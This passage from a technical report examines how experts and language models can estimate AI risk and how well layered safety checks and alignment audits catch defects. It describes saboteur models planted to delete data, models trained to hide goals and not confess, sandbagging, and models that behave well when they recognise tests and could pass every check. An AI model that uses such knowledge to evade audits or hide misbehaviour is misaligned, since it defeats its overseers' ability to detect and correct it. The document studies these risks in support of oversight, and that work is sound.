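Before using the language model for all the scenarios, SaferAI ran four tests, which the methodology paper summarises. The model's estimates reflected how long human teams had taken on Cybench tasks. Its estimates of how much attackers would gain from AI were broadly higher when the AI could solve harder tasks. The estimates also changed sensibly when SaferAI varied the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences, and they followed a similar trend to those of one of two groups of human experts. SaferAI also found that the model's estimates for the same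 AI system differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on which of the two benchmarks described that system's ability.

Only the Cybench test compared the model's answers with recorded facts, and those facts concern puzzles rather than attacks. The other tests show that the model's estimates are fairly coherent, but coherent estimates could still all be too low. The model's estimates also matched those of one human group, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they differed from the other group's and nobody knows which group was right.

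SaferAI accepts that comparing two methods cannot rule out that both are wrong. People and language models may well make the same mistake because they learn from the same published reports. Attackers, for example, reveal little about their work, and most of what they do reveal is about successful attacks. People and models that rely on these accounts are likely to overestimate how often attacks succeed. A developer would have the same problem if its engineers and its language model both learned how well a review works from reports of the defects it found.

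It is also unclear whether the human experts or the model were right where they disagreed. SaferAI thinks the model may underestimate the total risk. The model's stated reasons for its lower estimates were that Cybench contains only competition puzzles, and that an AI that solves them all may still be of limited use in a real attack. This argument is reasonable, and the human experts' estimates may have been too high.

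Better tests would compare predictions with results. SaferAI hopes to record predictions before *uplift studies*, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. It also expects a visible increase in one kind of ransomware attack once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies could look for this increase but would struggle to attribute it to a particular level of AI ability, because AI keeps improving while they collect the data.

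The benchmarks also go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% of Cybench when SaferAI made its estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result had reached about 93% by July 2026, and therefore rejects Cybench as a measure of risk. Once AI models solve every task, researchers can't use experts' answers about those tasks to tell a stronger model from a weaker one.

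### Priors and forecasts from language models

Other researchers have used language models to produce prior distributions, which analysts then update with data. Jackson and colleagues describe one such method, AutoElicit, which Capstick and colleagues designed for simple statistical models. Experts can add what they know in ordinary language, and the model uses this information when it generates the priors. Capstick and colleagues tested it on well-defined tasks such as classifying patients, which are much less ambiguous than most questions about AI risk.

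Selby and colleagues found that language models can produce informative priors but are biased towards well-documented subjects, and that different models give inconsistent answers. They also found the priors difficult to validate without true values. There is very little public documentation of a developer's internal reviews, so unless the developer includes its own records in the prompt, the model can only describe what reviews are like in general. Asking several models would also be sensible, since a large difference between their answers would show that at least one is unreliable.

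Language models have a respectable forecasting record, but it has little bearing on how well they can estimate defects. SaferAI cites 2024 work by Halawi and colleagues as evidence that the models can make reasonable, though not fully accurate, forecasts. Good Judgment reports that they still trail superforecasters on ForecastBench. Even if a model overtook the superforecasters, that would not show it can estimate how many defects a review misses, because ForecastBench has not yet covered the kind of specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

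SaferAI points out that a language model would be useful even if it only matched human forecasters, because it is faster and cheaper. A developer can easily test whether a model matches its experts by giving both the same calibration questions. The answers should come from unpublished audits, so that the model cannot have seen them in training.

### Who should make the estimates

The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed three possible sources of estimates: specialists in the field, skilled forecasters and language models. They considered specialists the most valid source, but few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well. Forecasters might do as well as specialists on some questions, but the participants doubted this would hold for highly technical ones, such as how much an AI ability helps at one step of a cyberattack. Some worried that nobody had properly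 validated language models as estimators, but there was strong interest in testing them because specialists are scarce and expensive.

Expert estimates are needed partly because evaluations are weak. Jackson and colleagues explain that evaluators usually simplify test conditions so that results are repeatable and easy to compare. Risk analysts want to know what happens when opponents adapt, targets vary and an attack takes many steps. SaferAI's questions show how experts fill this gap. Anyone can check which Cybench puzzles an AI model solves, but experts have to judge how that ability would affect ransomware attacks.

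SaferAI agrees that direct experiments would be better, but gives three reasons for using experts: experiments are costly, some are impossible (no researcher can have state spies attack real targets), and they cover only AI systems that already exist. The last two reasons are much weaker for a developer measuring how well its current checks work, because the checks already exist and staff can test them with planted defects. Expert estimates therefore seem easier to justify for future attackers than for current reviews, except where planting a realistic defect would be too difficult or dangerous.

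Using AI systems to estimate AI risk is also circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that as language models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates may become biased or even strategic. The problem would be most serious if a developer asked a model how likely an audit is to find misbehaviour in that same model. Even an honest model could give a poor answer, because if it cannot recognise a flaw in its own reasoning, it will not allow for that flaw when it judges the audit. A model from another company might help, but it could share many of the same blind spots.

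Jackson and colleagues do not think this rules out language models. They recommend combining the models' estimates with human oversight and using them in a structured process like those used for people. They also expect policymakers to trust language models less than human experts, even when both perform equally well. SaferAI had one security expert check all the model's estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. This is a useful precaution, but a person who sees a finished number may anchor on it. SaferAI acknowledges this risk for its baseline reviews.

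### Cyberattacks and biological attacks

Experts can estimate cyber risk partly from records, but they have almost no records to use for the risk of biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's steps to both risks.

| Factor | Evidence on cyberattacks | Evidence on biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Breach reports and crime statistics | Almost no sophisticated attempts in modern times |
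| Chance of success | Tests in which AI agents attack simulated networks | No record of anyone completing every stage |
| Harm per success | Surveys of victims and reported losses | Hypothetical numbers of casualties |

The evidence on cyber risk is still rough. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the complaints the FBI received in 2024 reported losses of only $16.6 billion. Researchers can, however, measure some of the quantities that experts estimate. In tests of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The samples are small and a simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended company, but an expert who had put the chance of success at 1% would have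 to reconsider.

Experts on biological attacks have to estimate the chance of success at a stage that hardly anyone has attempted. The lack of attacks does put an upper limit on how often they happen. If no attack of a certain kind had occurred in 30 years and the rate had been constant, that rate would probably be below one attack every ten years, since a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing none. We can't tell from this limit whether few people try or most who try fail, and AI could change either.

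Experiments have measured parts of the process. In 2024, researchers at RAND compared attack plans by teams with and without a language model and found no significant difference in viability. In Anthropic's later trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as those without, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that the trials were small, and that a model may perform below its ability if it recognises a test. They found no published biological study that estimates every stage of the process, starts from an explicit baseline and has been accepted across companies.

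Some of a developer's defects, such as common grading faults, resemble cyberattacks, because staff can correct the experts' estimates using the faults they later find. Others, such as a severe hidden behaviour that nobody has ever found, are more like biological attacks.

### Safeguards in the attack models

Neither SaferAI nor Anterola and colleagues asked experts how often a developer introduces defects or how often its checks find them. The nearest quantity in their models is how well safeguards keep dangerous abilities from attackers. The cyber study assumes that these safeguards always fail, because determined attackers could get around them at the time. For when safeguards improve, SaferAI suggests multiplying the damage by the chance that an attacker gains access.

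Anterola and colleagues do include such a factor. It is 1 if anyone can use the AI model through a public service, and lower if the developer restricts access. They chose the values themselves, without eliciting them from experts or measuring them, and describe them as illustrative. They also work backwards from a limit on expected harm. In their central case, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of expected harm a year. Keeping this below $1 billion would require safeguards that cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They present this as a target for auditors to test and don't claim that any existing safeguard meets it.

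A developer can work backwards in the same way before it consults experts. In the running example, an average of two datasets per release cause hidden behaviour. If the developer will accept an average of 0.1 such defects after the last check, its three checks together can miss at most 5% of the defects. With the invented detection probabilities, they miss 28%. Experts who cannot agree on an exact figure for the audit may still agree that the three checks together miss far more than 5%.

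## Allowing for checks that miss the same defects

In the running example, the review, test and audit together miss 28% of the datasets that cause hidden behaviour (kind B). This is the product of their miss probabilities, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, which is correct if each probability applies to the defects that earlier checks missed. But if the developer measured each check separately, on defects that no other check had examined, multiplying assumes that the checks are *independent*, meaning that a defect the review misses is no harder than any other for the test or the audit to find.

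That assumption is usually too optimistic, because some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the kind B defects are hard and half are easy:

| | Hard defects | Easy defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability of the review | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Detection probability of the test | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Detection probability of the audit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share that all three miss | 72% | 6% | 39% |

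Each check is as good on average as before, but the share of defects that escape rises from 28% to 39%. The expected number of residual defects rises from 0.56 to 0.78, and under the Poisson assumption the chance of at least one rises from 43% to 54%.

This happens because each check removes mostly easy defects and leaves a larger share of hard ones for the next. Hard defects make up 50% of those that reach the review, 62.5% of those that reach the test and 75% of those that reach the audit. The test therefore finds only 25% of the defects that reach it, and the audit only 35%. Multiplying the miss probabilities for these mixtures gives the correct overall miss probability, 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.39.

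### Why separate teams are not enough

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. They hoped that the versions would fail on different inputs, so that when one failed, another would still work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

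*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that systems in which three of the programs voted were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, showed why programs fail together even if the teams never communicate. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Two separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

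P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so assuming independence almost always makes two programs look safer than they are. In an invented example by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, 110 times as often.

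*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same argument to checks. Here θ is the chance that a check misses a particular defect. Suppose two separate teams audit the model in the running example with the same method. Each team misses 80% of hard defects and 20% of easy ones, so θ has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09. Together they miss 0.25 + 0.09 = 34% of the defects. The second audit finds 32% of the defects the first one missed, compared with 50% of all defects.

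### Combining different kinds of check

A different method may find the defects that another audit would miss. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to teams that work in different ways. For two checks A and B, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the defects that are hard for A to catch also tend to be hard for B. In the running example, the covariance for the review and the test is 0.04, so together they miss 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.60, or 60%, of defects. If the defects that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two checks together miss fewer defects than they would if they were independent.

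Littlewood and colleagues found both cases in data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to read code or to test how it worked, then given them two programs with eight planted faults each. The results came from 27 code readers and 36 testers. Some faults were much easier to find by one method than by the other. For example, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed the same fault in the second program.

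| Average share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, one person of each kind would miss fewer faults than two of the same kind, even in the first program, where the covariance was slightly positive. Littlewood and colleagues also proved more generally that if repeating either method would leave the same share of faults, using each once leaves a smaller share. If one method is much better, repeating it can still be the right choice.

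The experiment is encouraging, but it probably shows less overlap than a developer should expect. The students worked separately, so the figures for pairs were calculated, and nobody observed a tester looking for the faults that a code reader had missed. The psychologists also planted only faults that either method could in principle detect. A real product can contain faults that neither method can find, which would increase the overlap.

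Outside such experiments, the variation in difficulty is seldom known. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls Eckhardt and Lee's model essentially conceptual for this reason. Littlewood and colleagues are more hopeful about measuring the variation for checks, because many people can examine the same planted faults, whereas hardly anyone can afford to have many teams write the same program.

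A developer can calculate a worst case without knowing how difficult each defect is to catch. Checks used together cannot miss more defects than the best of them misses alone, so the three checks in the running example miss at most 50%, which leaves at most one residual defect on average. Partial knowledge of difficulty can lower this worst case. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives an upper limit for a system with two safety channels when engineers know how difficulty varies for only one of them. Similarly, suppose the developer knows that the audit misses 80% of hard defects and 20% of easy ones, but knows only that the review misses 80% overall. In the worst case, the review misses every hard defect and 60% of the easy ones. The two checks together then miss 46% of defects, compared with 40% if they were independent.

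### Shared tools and recognised tests

Checks can also miss the same defects because they share tools, staff or information. The formulas above assume that, for any particular defect, a miss by one check does not make a miss by another more likely. That is false if the review and the test rely on the same AI scanner. Under the formulas, the review and the test in the running example together miss 30% of the easy defects (0.6 × 0.5). If the shared scanner causes the review to miss every easy defect that the test misses, they together miss 50%. The share of all kind B defects that escape then rises from 39% to 41%. The increase is small because most of the defects that escape are hard ones, which the review and the test nearly always miss.

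Separating the staff keeps them from sharing useful information. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, Boeing decided against using separately written programs in its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. An AI developer that isolates its auditors from its reviewers would likewise prevent the auditors from learning what the reviewers found suspicious.

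A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass every check that relies on observing its behaviour. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, models treated real systems as simulated, which suggests that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect what it does.

The remedy depends on why the checks miss the same defects. If some defects are hard for every current check to find, the developer needs a check that works differently. If two checks share a scanner, replacing it in one of them may be enough. If the model can detect tests of its behaviour, adding more of them will not help much.

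### Rushed projects

The inputs can also depend on each other from one release to the next. As Bloomfield and Guerra warned, a project with more faults may also have weaker reviews, and a rush can weaken the other checks too. Suppose half of all releases are rushed, and ignore the difference between hard and easy defects:

| | Normal release | Rushed release | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind B defects introduced | 1 | 3 | 2 |
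| Detection probability of the review | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Detection probability of the test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Detection probability of the audit | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share that all three miss | 12.6% | 50.4% | 31.5% |
| Expected residual defects | 0.13 | 1.51 | 0.82 |

This example predicts 0.82 residual defects, up from 0.56 in the original example, even though the average inputs are the same. Part of the increase occurs because the checks weaken together, which raises the average share of defects missed from 28% to 31.5%. That alone would give 0.63 residual defects. The rest occurs because the checks are weakest when the most defects enter.

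Experts can describe a normal release and a rushed one more easily than they can estimate a correlation between introduction rates and detection probabilities. Separate estimates for the two cases are also more useful to a manager than an average, because the manager usually knows which kind of release this is. Under the Poisson assumption, the chance of at least one residual defect is 12% in a normal release and 78% in a rushed one.

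### Asking experts about overlap

A developer can ask experts about overlap between checks in several ways. The most direct is to ask about the defects that earlier checks missed, as the questions for the running example already do. The basic formula can use these answers without extra inputs. In the example with hard and easy defects, the correct answers are 20% for the review, 25% for the test and 35% for the audit.

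These questions are hard to answer. Experts rarely see the defects that checks miss, so they may think of typical defects instead and answer 50% for the audit. A good record at estimating single quantities is weak evidence that an expert can judge dependence, because the skill may not carry over. The answers also apply to only one order of checks, so a developer that moves the audit before the test has to ask again.

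Another way is to describe classes of defect and ask experts about each one separately. This is probably the easiest way for them, because they can picture real examples. The classes should depend on something staff can recognise in advance, such as the type of training data behind a hidden behaviour, which made a large difference in AuditBench. A class defined as "defects that are hard to find" would encourage circular reasoning.

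Littlewood and colleagues applied this to the railway data by dividing the 16 faults into four that involved the labels for train routes and 12 that did not. Code readers missed 70% of the label faults and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. From these four averages and the share of faults in each class, they calculated that a code reader and a tester would both miss 18.8% of the faults, compared with 18.9% from the full data. For two code readers, the averages gave 20.7%, but the full data gave 24.4%. Class averages overstate the benefit of repeating a check because faults within a class still differ in difficulty. The estimate for a code reader and a tester was so accurate partly by luck, because within each class the faults that were hard for code readers were no harder than others for testers.

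Developers also need to know what share of defects belongs to each class. In the example, half of the kind B defects are hard, but only 23% of those that the checks find are. Experts who learn from developers' records of found defects will therefore underestimate how many hard defects there are.

Nuclear engineers use a simpler method for backup equipment, such as emergency diesel generators, which a single maintenance mistake can disable all at once. *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures* (Zitrou, 2006) describes the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components together. If each of three generators fails once in 1,000 attempts and the beta factor is 10%, all three fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, compared with once in a billion if their failures were independent.

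One way to adapt this to checks is to suppose that a share c of defects is invisible to every check, and that the checks miss the other defects independently. If their overall miss probabilities are m₁, m₂ and m₃, then:

Share that all three miss = c + (m₁ − c)(m₂ − c)(m₃ − c) / (1 − c)²

If c is 10% of the audit's misses, or 0.05, the result for kind B is 29%. Reaching the 39% in the example with hard and easy defects would take a c of about 0.32, or 64% of the audit's misses. So a fraction that seems cautious for reliable machinery can be far too low for checks that miss many defects.

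Zitrou explains that the beta factor is popular because it needs little data. But it treats every common cause as disabling all the components, so it will overstate the overlap if a shared scanner affects the review and the test but not the audit. Experts must also supply a fraction that they may have no experience estimating.

British analysts often use the Unified Partial Method to avoid asking for the fraction directly. They rate a system on features such as the physical separation of its components and the training of its staff, then use a table of scores to convert the ratings into a beta factor. An AI developer could rate its checks on whether they share staff, tools or data. But the scores in an earlier version of the method were chosen so that the highest and lowest possible results agreed with observed failures and accepted values, and developers have no comparable record for AI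 checks. The method also adds the scores, so it can't account for cases where one defence matters more when another is weak.

| Method | Estimates needed for kind B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection after earlier misses | 3 | Experts may picture typical defects |
| Detection by class of defect | 7 | Difficulty varies within a class, and records undercount the hard class |
| Common-cause fraction | 4 | One number must cover every kind of overlap |

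It seems best to ask about classes of defect first and calculate what the answers imply for each later check. If the answers imply that the audit finds only 35% of the defects that reach it, the organisers can ask the experts whether they believe that figure. An expert who still thinks it is 50% may know of a kind of defect that is easy to find but that the first two checks overlook. The common-cause fraction is more useful for testing how much the result would change if all the checks missed the same defects.

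### Anthropic's "bumpers"

One strategy for avoiding misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, depends heavily on how often safety checks miss the same defects. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay that gives its author's own opinions, compares these checks to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It recommends "many largely-independent lines of defense", including trying to provoke bad behaviour, examining the model's internal workings, and monitoring it after release. If a check reveals misalignment, developers look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. The essay concedes that no single method is reliable enough, but argues that half a dozen good ones should be able to detect potentially catastrophic misalignment in early human-level systems.

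The table shows how independent the bumpers would have to be. It assumes that each bumper detects half of all severely misaligned models, and gives the share that would pass every bumper if there were some that no bumper could detect and the bumpers were otherwise independent.

| Share invisible to every bumper | 3 bumpers | 6 bumpers | 12 bumpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
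| 1% | 13.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 15.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

A small shared blind spot hardly matters with three bumpers, but with six it can account for most of the failures, and doubling the number of bumpers then helps little. For six such bumpers to miss no more than 2% of misaligned models, at most about 0.5% can be invisible to all of them. Better bumpers would raise this limit, but never above 2%.

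Bumpers can fall short even if they share only a partial blind spot. Suppose half of misaligned models are easy to detect and half are hard, and each bumper detects 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each bumper still detects 50% overall, but six bumpers together would miss 13%, about eight times as many as if they were independent.

The essay argues that a misaligned model would have to hide its intentions in both its internal workings and its written reasoning, and also tell real opportunities for harm from staged ones. Its case rests on this argument rather than on multiplying probabilities. A model that is good at one of these tasks might be bad at another, much as some railway faults were hard for code readers to find but easy for testers. This is a good reason to expect less overlap in what these checks miss than in what six tests of behaviour miss. The reason is weaker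 if a single ability, such as skill at reasoning about safety checks, helps a model with all of these tasks. The essay accepts that the strategy is likely to start failing once systems become much better than people at such reasoning.

It also lists findings that would cast doubt on a whole set of bumpers. One is that a model reasons carefully about how to evade several of them, which would be direct evidence of a common cause. Another is that a model misbehaves in a staged situation while its internal workings look harmless. On its own, this second finding is weaker evidence of overlap, because one bumper caught what another missed, which often happens with independent checks too.

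The essay proposes that researchers who know all the bumpers look for overlap by trying to build a misaligned model that gets past every one. Success would reveal a shared weakness, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can build only a few of the many possible misaligned models. Researchers can also plant defects to measure how often the same defect escapes several checks.

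Repeated use can make the bumpers less reliable. Each time developers change the training until a warning disappears, they may remove the misalignment or only its visible signs. If they remove only the signs, the model becomes more likely to pass while misaligned. Anthropic's essay suggests that an excellent and varied set of bumpers might still work after thousands of such rounds, but that a set of two or three could fail after a handful.

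A long series of failed attempts is worrying even if the bumpers work as well as before. Suppose they miss 5% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If training produces a misaligned model 20% of the time, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. But repeated failures suggest that training goes wrong much more often. If it goes wrong 90% of the time, a model that passes has a 31% chance of being misaligned. The essay therefore advises developers who need many attempts to look for new bumpers they can add late in the process.

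## Correcting the estimates with measurements

If a review finds only four defects, the developers may have introduced few, or the review may have missed most of them. Suppose experts think two explanations are equally likely: an average of 20 defects enter each release and the review finds 20% of them, or an average of 5 enter and it finds 80%. Both explanations imply an average of four defects found per release, and under the Poisson assumption they imply the same probability distribution for that number. Even the review records of a hundred releases could not show which explanation is right, although the review misses an average of 16 defects per release under the first and only 1 under the second. Statisticians call this an *identification problem* because different values of the unknown quantities imply the same distribution of data.

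Planted defects solve the problem because staff know how many there are. If they plant ten and the review finds three, that result is 256 times as likely with a detection probability of 20% as with 80%. The experts' even odds become 256 to 1 in favour of 20%, so about 16 defects probably remain.

### Updating the experts' distributions

An expert's beta distribution for a detection probability is easy to update. If it has parameters a and b, and the check finds k of n planted defects, the new distribution is:

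Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Suppose the experts in the running example know little about the audit, the third check. For its chance of finding a defect of kind B (data that causes a hidden behaviour), they choose Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 0.5 and a 90% interval from 0.14 to 0.86 and carries only as much weight as four planted defects. The audit then finds 3 of 10 planted defects. The new distribution is Beta(5, 9), with a mean of 5/14, or 0.36, and a 90% interval from 0.17 to 0.57. Since 1.12 defects of kind B reach the audit on average, the expected number of residual defects rises from 0.56 to 1.12 × 0.64 = 0.72.

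If the starting estimate is the more confident Beta(20, 20), which also has a mean of 0.5, the same result gives a detection probability of 0.46 and 0.60 residual defects. The organisers should therefore fix the weight of the experts' opinion before anyone sees the result. Otherwise, staff could choose the weight that gives the answer they want.

Once the developer knows roughly how well its checks work, the number of defects they find becomes informative about the introduction rate. If the experts' distribution for that rate is a gamma distribution, the updated mean is:

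New mean = (shape + defects found) / (1/scale + releases × share found)

A shape of 2 and a scale of 1 give the running example's average of two kind B defects per release. With the new figure for the audit, the three checks together find 64% of kind B defects. If they found three such defects in the last four releases, the new mean is (2 + 3) / (1 + 4 × 0.64) = 1.40, which leaves 0.51 residual defects. With the old audit figure of 0.5, the same records would give a mean of 1.29 and 0.36 residual defects.

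The planted defects must resemble the ones that reach the check. In the example with hard and easy defects, the audit finds 50% of all defects but only 35% of those that the review and the test miss. A developer that plants defects just before the audit would measure the 50%, but the barrier model requires the 35%. Planting them before the review and following them through every check is better. If the developer plants 50, about 14 should escape if the checks miss defects independently, and 19 or 20 if they miss the same ones as often as in that example. The number that escape already reflects the overlap in what the checks miss, so nobody has to estimate it.

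Staff can easily test whether reviewers catch faulty grading by adding a few bad environments to a batch and withdrawing them afterwards. The reviewers should not know which batches contain them, since people who expect a test may take more care than usual. Testing whether an audit catches hidden behaviours is harder. Staff should not plant these in a model that customers will use, so they have to train separate copies, and each copy gives the audit only one or a few defects to find.

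### How often audits find planted behaviours

Several groups have trained models with planted problems and asked auditors to find them. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one AI agent held hundreds of conversations with test models and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read many transcripts to confirm them. Another agent found the hidden goal of a single model in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings.

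Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

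| Study | Planted | Auditor | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 behaviours | Agent, with a person reading transcripts | 7 of 10 |
| Anthropic | 1 hidden goal | Single agent | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic | 1 hidden goal | Many agents pooling findings | 42% of attempts |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 saboteurs | Agent alone | 1 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 saboteurs | Agent and researcher | 3 of 3 |
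| AuditBench | 14 behaviours in 56 models | Agent with ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench | 14 behaviours in 56 models | Agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |

The small studies leave a wide range of possible detection rates. An audit that detects 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, and catching 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors missed models that hid their abilities and wrongly accused harmless ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues say that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

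AuditBench is much larger. The researchers ran their agent 16 times on each of the 56 models, making 896 attempts for each set of tools. However, the effective sample is smaller than 896 because the attempts repeatedly test for the same 14 behaviours, which differ greatly in difficulty. With ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. The average is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would find a behaviour outside these 14.

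The human auditor made a large difference in the sabotage study. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but mentioned it in its overall report for only one of the three models. For the other two, the evidence got lost among thousands of conversations, many with milder signs of trouble. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A developer that measured the agent and auditor together could not rely on the measured rate if it then let the agent work alone to save time.

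### Do planted defects resemble natural ones?

All these studies measure how well auditors find defects that researchers planted, and natural defects could be harder or easier to find. Anthropic warns that artificial behaviours may not represent those in real models. AuditBench gives a reason to expect natural ones to be harder to find. Its researchers planted each behaviour through short, narrow extra training, which earlier research suggests leaves clear traces inside a model. A behaviour that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave fainter traces.

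Their agent also had an easier task than a real auditor. It knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is a problem at all, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".

Other features made the planted behaviours harder to find than many natural ones. The AuditBench researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas a model that developed a bad behaviour by accident may admit it when asked. In the sabotage study, even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the current commercial model.

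Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, but the method of planting clearly matters. Across all the tools in AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models (trained on documents) and 22.2% on the hardest (trained on demonstrations, and more strongly against confessing). If these were the audit's detection probabilities in the running example, 0.55 or 0.87 kind B defects would remain, respectively. A developer should plant defects in several ways and report the results separately, because an average would depend on how many defects it planted in each way.

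The developer can also give planted defects less weight than natural ones. If the experts think each planted defect is worth half a natural one as evidence, 3 finds out of 10 count as 1.5 out of 5. The distribution becomes Beta(3.5, 5.5), with a mean of 0.39, and the number of residual defects is 0.68 instead of 0.72. The lower weight widens the interval but does not remove bias. If planted defects are always easier to find, planting more of them only makes the developer more confident in an estimated detection rate that is too high.

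Real past defects may be the best ones to plant. Those that the developer's checks caught are probably easier to catch than average, and those that the checks missed but were found later are probably harder, so using both sets would show how much the results depend on which defects are planted. The results also provide known answers for calibration questions, which would help address a concern raised at Jackson and colleagues' workshop, that nobody had properly validated language models as estimators.

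### Two reviewers and the defects that both missed

Developers can also estimate the number of missed defects without planting any. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, *capture-recapture*, works for defects if two reviewers search the same material separately.

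Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faulty environments and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12, so she probably finds about half of all faulty environments. If her 10 are half of them, there are about 20:

Estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so they missed about 4. The formula fails if they have none in common, because it then divides by zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this:

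Estimated total = (12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 19.4

Both formulas assume that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first reviewer found it. If some faults are hard for everyone, both reviewers find mostly the easy ones, so their lists overlap a lot and they seem to have found nearly everything. For example, suppose there are 15 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 15 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each finds 13.5 faults, with 9.75 in common. The simple formula gives a total of 18.7, which suggests that together they missed one or two faults, when they actually missed nearly 13.

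The formula instead overestimates the total if the reviewers specialise. If one looks for faulty grading and the other for tasks with no honest solution, their lists may share only 2 faults, and the formula would then give a total of 60.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, used simulations to measure how large these errors can be. They compared six formulas under 48 conditions, which differed in the share of hard defects, how much harder these were, and how skilled the two inspectors were. For each condition, they simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects. Chapman's formula did best overall, partly because it was the only one of the six that both accounted for differences in skill and always produced an answer.

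It still did badly when defects varied greatly in difficulty. The table shows four conditions in which each inspector finds an easy defect 45% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time.

| Hard defects | Found by either inspector, on average | Actually missed | Median estimate of the total (true total 30) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 21 | 9 | 29 | −3% |
| 10 of 30 | 15 | 15 | 20 | −33% |
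| 20 of 30 | 9 | 21 | 13 | −57% |
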